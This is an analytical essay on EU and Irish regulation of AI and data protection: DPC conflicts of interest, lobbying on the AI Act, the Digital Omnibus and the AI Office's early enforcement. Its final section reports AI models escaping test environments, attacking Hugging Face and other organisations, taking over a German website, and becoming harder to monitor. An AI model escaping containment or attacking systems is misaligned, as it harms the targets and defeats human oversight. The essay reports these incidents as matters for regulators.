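Sweeney's former job is undisputed and creates at least the appearance of a conflict of interest in cases about Meta. Ryan's conclusion that the state didn't want an effective enforcer is an inference. In the appointment's defence, Irish law requires an open competition run by the Public Appointments Service, which then recommends a candidate to the government. General criteria are also common in advertisements for senior public jobs. Sweeney shares responsibility with two other commissioners, and the DPC has fined Google and the owner of Tinder since she joined. But neither case involved Meta, so they don't test Ryan's main concern.

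### How the DPC supervises AI

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) already supervises many AI products under the GDPR, and its record is another test of whether it is too close to the companies. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the work of its unit for multinational technology companies from 2021 to 2025. Companies consult the unit voluntarily before a new product starts processing people's data, and the unit recommends changes to reduce the risks. The DPC calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and keeps it separate from its formal inquiries. It reports that this work has increased significantly, partly because of generative AI.

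The approach can protect people much sooner than a fine. Euronews (2025) reported that in 2024 the DPC ordered Meta to halt an AI tool over the use of Facebook and Instagram users' data to train its language models. An inquiry into the same question could have taken years. But the voluntary approach relies on companies being open about their plans. It also produces no draft decision for other regulators to object to, as a formal cross-border case would, so outsiders find it harder to judge whether the DPC asked for enough. This is quite different from the "investigative and sceptical" culture that Shrishak wanted.

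In August 2024 the DPC went to the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from training Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed within days to suspend this, and the DPC ended the case in September after X made the commitment permanent. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training. The inquiry gives some support to Ryan's view that the settlement failed, but the DPC's willingness to take X to court and then investigate it suggests that the regulator is not simply captured.

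### What happened to the call for recusal

Like Ryan, scores of European academics called for recusal. They wrote in an open letter to the Financial Times that they expected Ireland to stay out of data regulation and taxation, because its reliance on "giant non-EU firms" created conflicts of interest.

The fullest reply came from Scott (2026), a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe’s Digital Agenda is Really Set*. Scott argues that a presidency mostly inherits its agenda. Ireland's priorities, including simpler rules and wider use of AI, closely follow those that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has pursued since her second term began in 2024. Scott therefore thinks people who dislike this agenda should complain to Brussels. Scott also points out that France, the largest recipient of EU farm money, chaired sensitive talks on farm policy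 in 2022 without comparable calls for it to step aside.

Scott is persuasive about where the agenda comes from. The comparison with France is less convincing, because France had an interest in farm money but no duty to police farms in the rest of the EU, whereas other countries depend on Ireland to enforce the GDPR against the largest technology companies. Ireland's agreement with the Commission does not remove the conflict of interest either. It means a chair who stands to gain from lighter rules has little reason to slow down a proposal for them.

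Scott wrote on 23 July 2026 that recusal was "not on the cards", and Ireland kept the chair. A week later, Burke described how Ireland would "steer the European Union agenda", and the government was preparing to host an AI summit in Dublin in October. Ryan had urged Berlin, Paris, Warsaw, Madrid and Brussels to pressure Ireland if it refused to step aside. António Costa, the president of the European Council, instead called Ireland "an honest broker" during a visit to Dublin.

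## Does enforcement from Brussels avoid the problem, and what has lobbying changed?

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose AI models, so Irish regulators have no authority over these models. According to the Act's preamble, this makes the best use of expertise at EU level. Few national authorities could test such a model, and the same model may be used in products in all 27 member states.

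Where a provider has its headquarters does not affect who supervises it, so the GDPR's Irish bottleneck cannot recur under enforcement from Brussels. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, also expects central enforcement to avoid the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR.

### What the AI Office can do

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers:

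- **Information (Article 91):** it can demand documents and answers from a provider.
- **Evaluation (Article 92):** it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can require access to the model, including its source code.
- **Corrections (Article 93):** it can order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Fines (Article 101):** it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

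Christoph estimates that a 3% fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

Before ordering corrections, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments. If the commitments address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This process looks a little like the amicable resolutions that ICCL criticised in Ireland, but it concerns the model as a whole rather than one person's complaint. Fines should be easier to collect than Ireland's GDPR fines, because an appeal to the EU's courts does not automatically suspend a Commission fine.

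The drawback is that enforcement depends on one body, the AI Office. Germany can act against a dangerous hiring tool that Ireland ignores, but no national authority can take over the case if the office ignores a dangerous model. A scientific panel can alert the office to systemic risks, and national authorities can ask it to act, but neither can overrule it the way the European Data Protection Board overrules the Irish regulator.

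The office also sits inside the Commission, which Ryan blames for failing to press governments over the GDPR. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, is a better comparison than that failure, because the Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms rather than by suing member states. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the act's main duties taking effect, although none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

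Political pressure is a more serious concern. Unlike an independent regulator, the Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy and promotes AI, so it has reasons to go easy on American companies. It does not always do so. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act.

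### The lobbying of 2023

Technology companies tried to narrow the rules on these models while the EU was still writing them. The most detailed account is *Byte by byte*, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of corporate lobbying, published shortly before the final deal of December 2023. Ryan's remarks about lobbying, such as his account of Meta's tactics on consent, are about technology companies more generally.

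In March 2023 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk when they produce complex text without human oversight. Members reported 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month that year. The Parliament then dropped the idea and proposed separate duties for "foundation models", its term for models that can be adapted to many uses.

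Microsoft and OpenAI opposed strict rules, arguing that the law should regulate risky applications rather than the underlying technology. Google compared rules for the most advanced models to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat. An open letter from 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability. France, which hoped its start-up Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI, also thought the Parliament's rules were too strict.

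Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and trade associations had much better access to policymakers than their critics did. Industry accounted for 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament reported in 2023, and for 84 of the 97 that senior Commission officials held, compared with 12 for civil society groups. The technology sector's lobbying budgets rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million, but that money covered all digital laws, not just the AI Act.

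These figures show who was in the room, but not whose arguments prevailed. The final Act is a better guide, and the companies' results there were mixed:

| What companies wanted | What the final Act provides |
|---|---|
| No separate tier for the most advanced models (Google) | A separate tier for models with "systemic risk" |
| Rules only for the most capable models (Microsoft) | Documentation and copyright duties for most models, but duties to assess and reduce systemic risk only for the most capable |
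| No mention of independent experts (Microsoft) | No general duty on providers to use them, though the AI Office can appoint its own |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft) | A public summary of training data |
| "Energy efficiency" instead of "environmental impact" (Microsoft) | Documentation of energy use only |
| No duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot (Google, Microsoft) | A duty to tell them, unless it is obvious |

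In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any binding rules for foundation models, but the final Act includes some. Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing much-needed requirements for these models is therefore too strong for the law as adopted. But the companies did avoid compulsory outside checks, so the public depends on the AI Office to find out whether a provider's own risk assessment is adequate.

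The rules on high-risk systems also moved in the companies' favor. Microsoft wanted providers to decide for themselves whether a system was high-risk and to show their reasoning only if an authority asked. The law came close to this in July 2026, when the EU dropped the requirement for a public summary of that reasoning.

### The dispute over the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers in general terms and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

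Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, while X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares. X thereby avoided the code's commitments on copyright and transparency, but it must still meet the Act's requirements on both.

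More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for model providers took effect on time in August 2025. Three months later, however, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

### Would enforcement help Europe more than deregulation?

That proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025. Shortly before its publication, Ryan and Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, attacked the leaked plans in a Guardian essay, *The EU has let US tech giants run riot* (Riekeles and Ryan, 2025). They denied that too much AI regulation is holding Europe back, and wrote that Europe promotes its AI laws loudly and "then neglects to enforce them".

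The essay's claim of neglect was premature for the AI Act, because the Commission could not yet fine a model provider and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The essay's evidence is mostly about the GDPR.

Riekeles and Ryan's economic argument is also about the GDPR. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose cannot automatically use it for an unrelated one. Riekeles and Ryan say that documents from a US court case show Meta using data from one service to support others, such as targeted advertising. They argue that this lets large firms extend their dominance from one market to the next and leaves European firms no room to grow. They write that enforcing this one principle "would effectively break up every giant US tech firm". Ryan (2025) had argued in *Europe Isn’t Weak—It Just Pretends To Be* that Europe could not be competitive unless the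 GDPR was enforced in Ireland, and that Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy had missed this.

Companies plausibly gain an advantage by combining data unlawfully, and stopping them would plausibly help competitors. The prediction of a break-up is much less certain. The GDPR allows a company to reuse data if people consent or the new purpose is compatible with the old one, so Meta might respond to strict enforcement by asking users for new consent rather than separating its businesses. Google, Meta and Microsoft were also dominant before the GDPR applied, and data protection law would not remove their advantages in money, staff and computing power, so European start-ups might still struggle to compete.

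In the essay, Riekeles and Ryan also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models impressed the AI industry in early 2025. They write that it emerged under rules "far stricter than Europe's", including checks before release, and that these rules appear not to have harmed Chinese innovation. This is a fair reply to the claim that strict rules make leading AI impossible. But one company's success doesn't show whether the rules held other companies back, and China's rules for generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public, not research. The example also doesn't show that enforcing the GDPR would produce a similar company in Europe.

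The case for simplification is also stronger than the essay suggests. The high-risk rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Smaller firms also bear compliance costs whether or not Ireland acts against Meta. Europe could enforce the GDPR against large companies and still simplify the rules for small ones.

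Riekeles and Ryan are more convincing about some of the proposed changes to the GDPR itself. They objected to a plan to make it easier for companies to claim their AI training data is legal. Relaxing the rules could reward a large company that has already collected data unlawfully, while a competitor that obeyed the law would have less data to use.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU adopted the part on AI in July 2026. This delayed the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028.

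The delay gave companies 16 more months to launch systems that may never have to comply. Orrick notes that a system in the first group that is on the market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

Other changes made the law stricter. The EU banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The EU also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines.

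This last change in the Omnibus moves some enforcement away from Ireland, the country Ryan trusts least, where many of these companies have their European headquarters. ICCL's complaint about TikTok's recommender systems, which it could not file in Dublin in 2025, would now probably go to Brussels. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission's new powers extend to prohibited practices. However, the Omnibus also postponed many of the rules to be enforced.

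The European Union's July regulation amended the AI Act and laws on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. The changes to the GDPR are in a separate proposal.

### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office began enforcing the Act with a small staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Christoph reported that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

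These few people had serious cases from the start. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission was talking to both companies by the end of the month, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

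The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

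Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. So some companies had failed to publish a required document for a year, and the first formal response was a questionnaire. But the Commission could not compel an answer before August, and a company that ignores a follow-up request risks a fine.

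It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received any of the August requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the office had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about OpenAI agents taking over a German website (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models if necessary. He would not say when OpenAI had filed the report. Cornelißen points out that the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

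*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that by October the office had concluded that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily were not enough, and sent both companies formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

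Virkkunen said that month that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers disagree, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could answer that providers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and that the exemption does not cover a model already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a large gap that enforcement could not close.

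On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December it had announced no formal proceedings against either company and had not announced fines on any model provider. Four months is too short for the lack of fines to mean much, but the office has yet to show that it will order a company to change anything.
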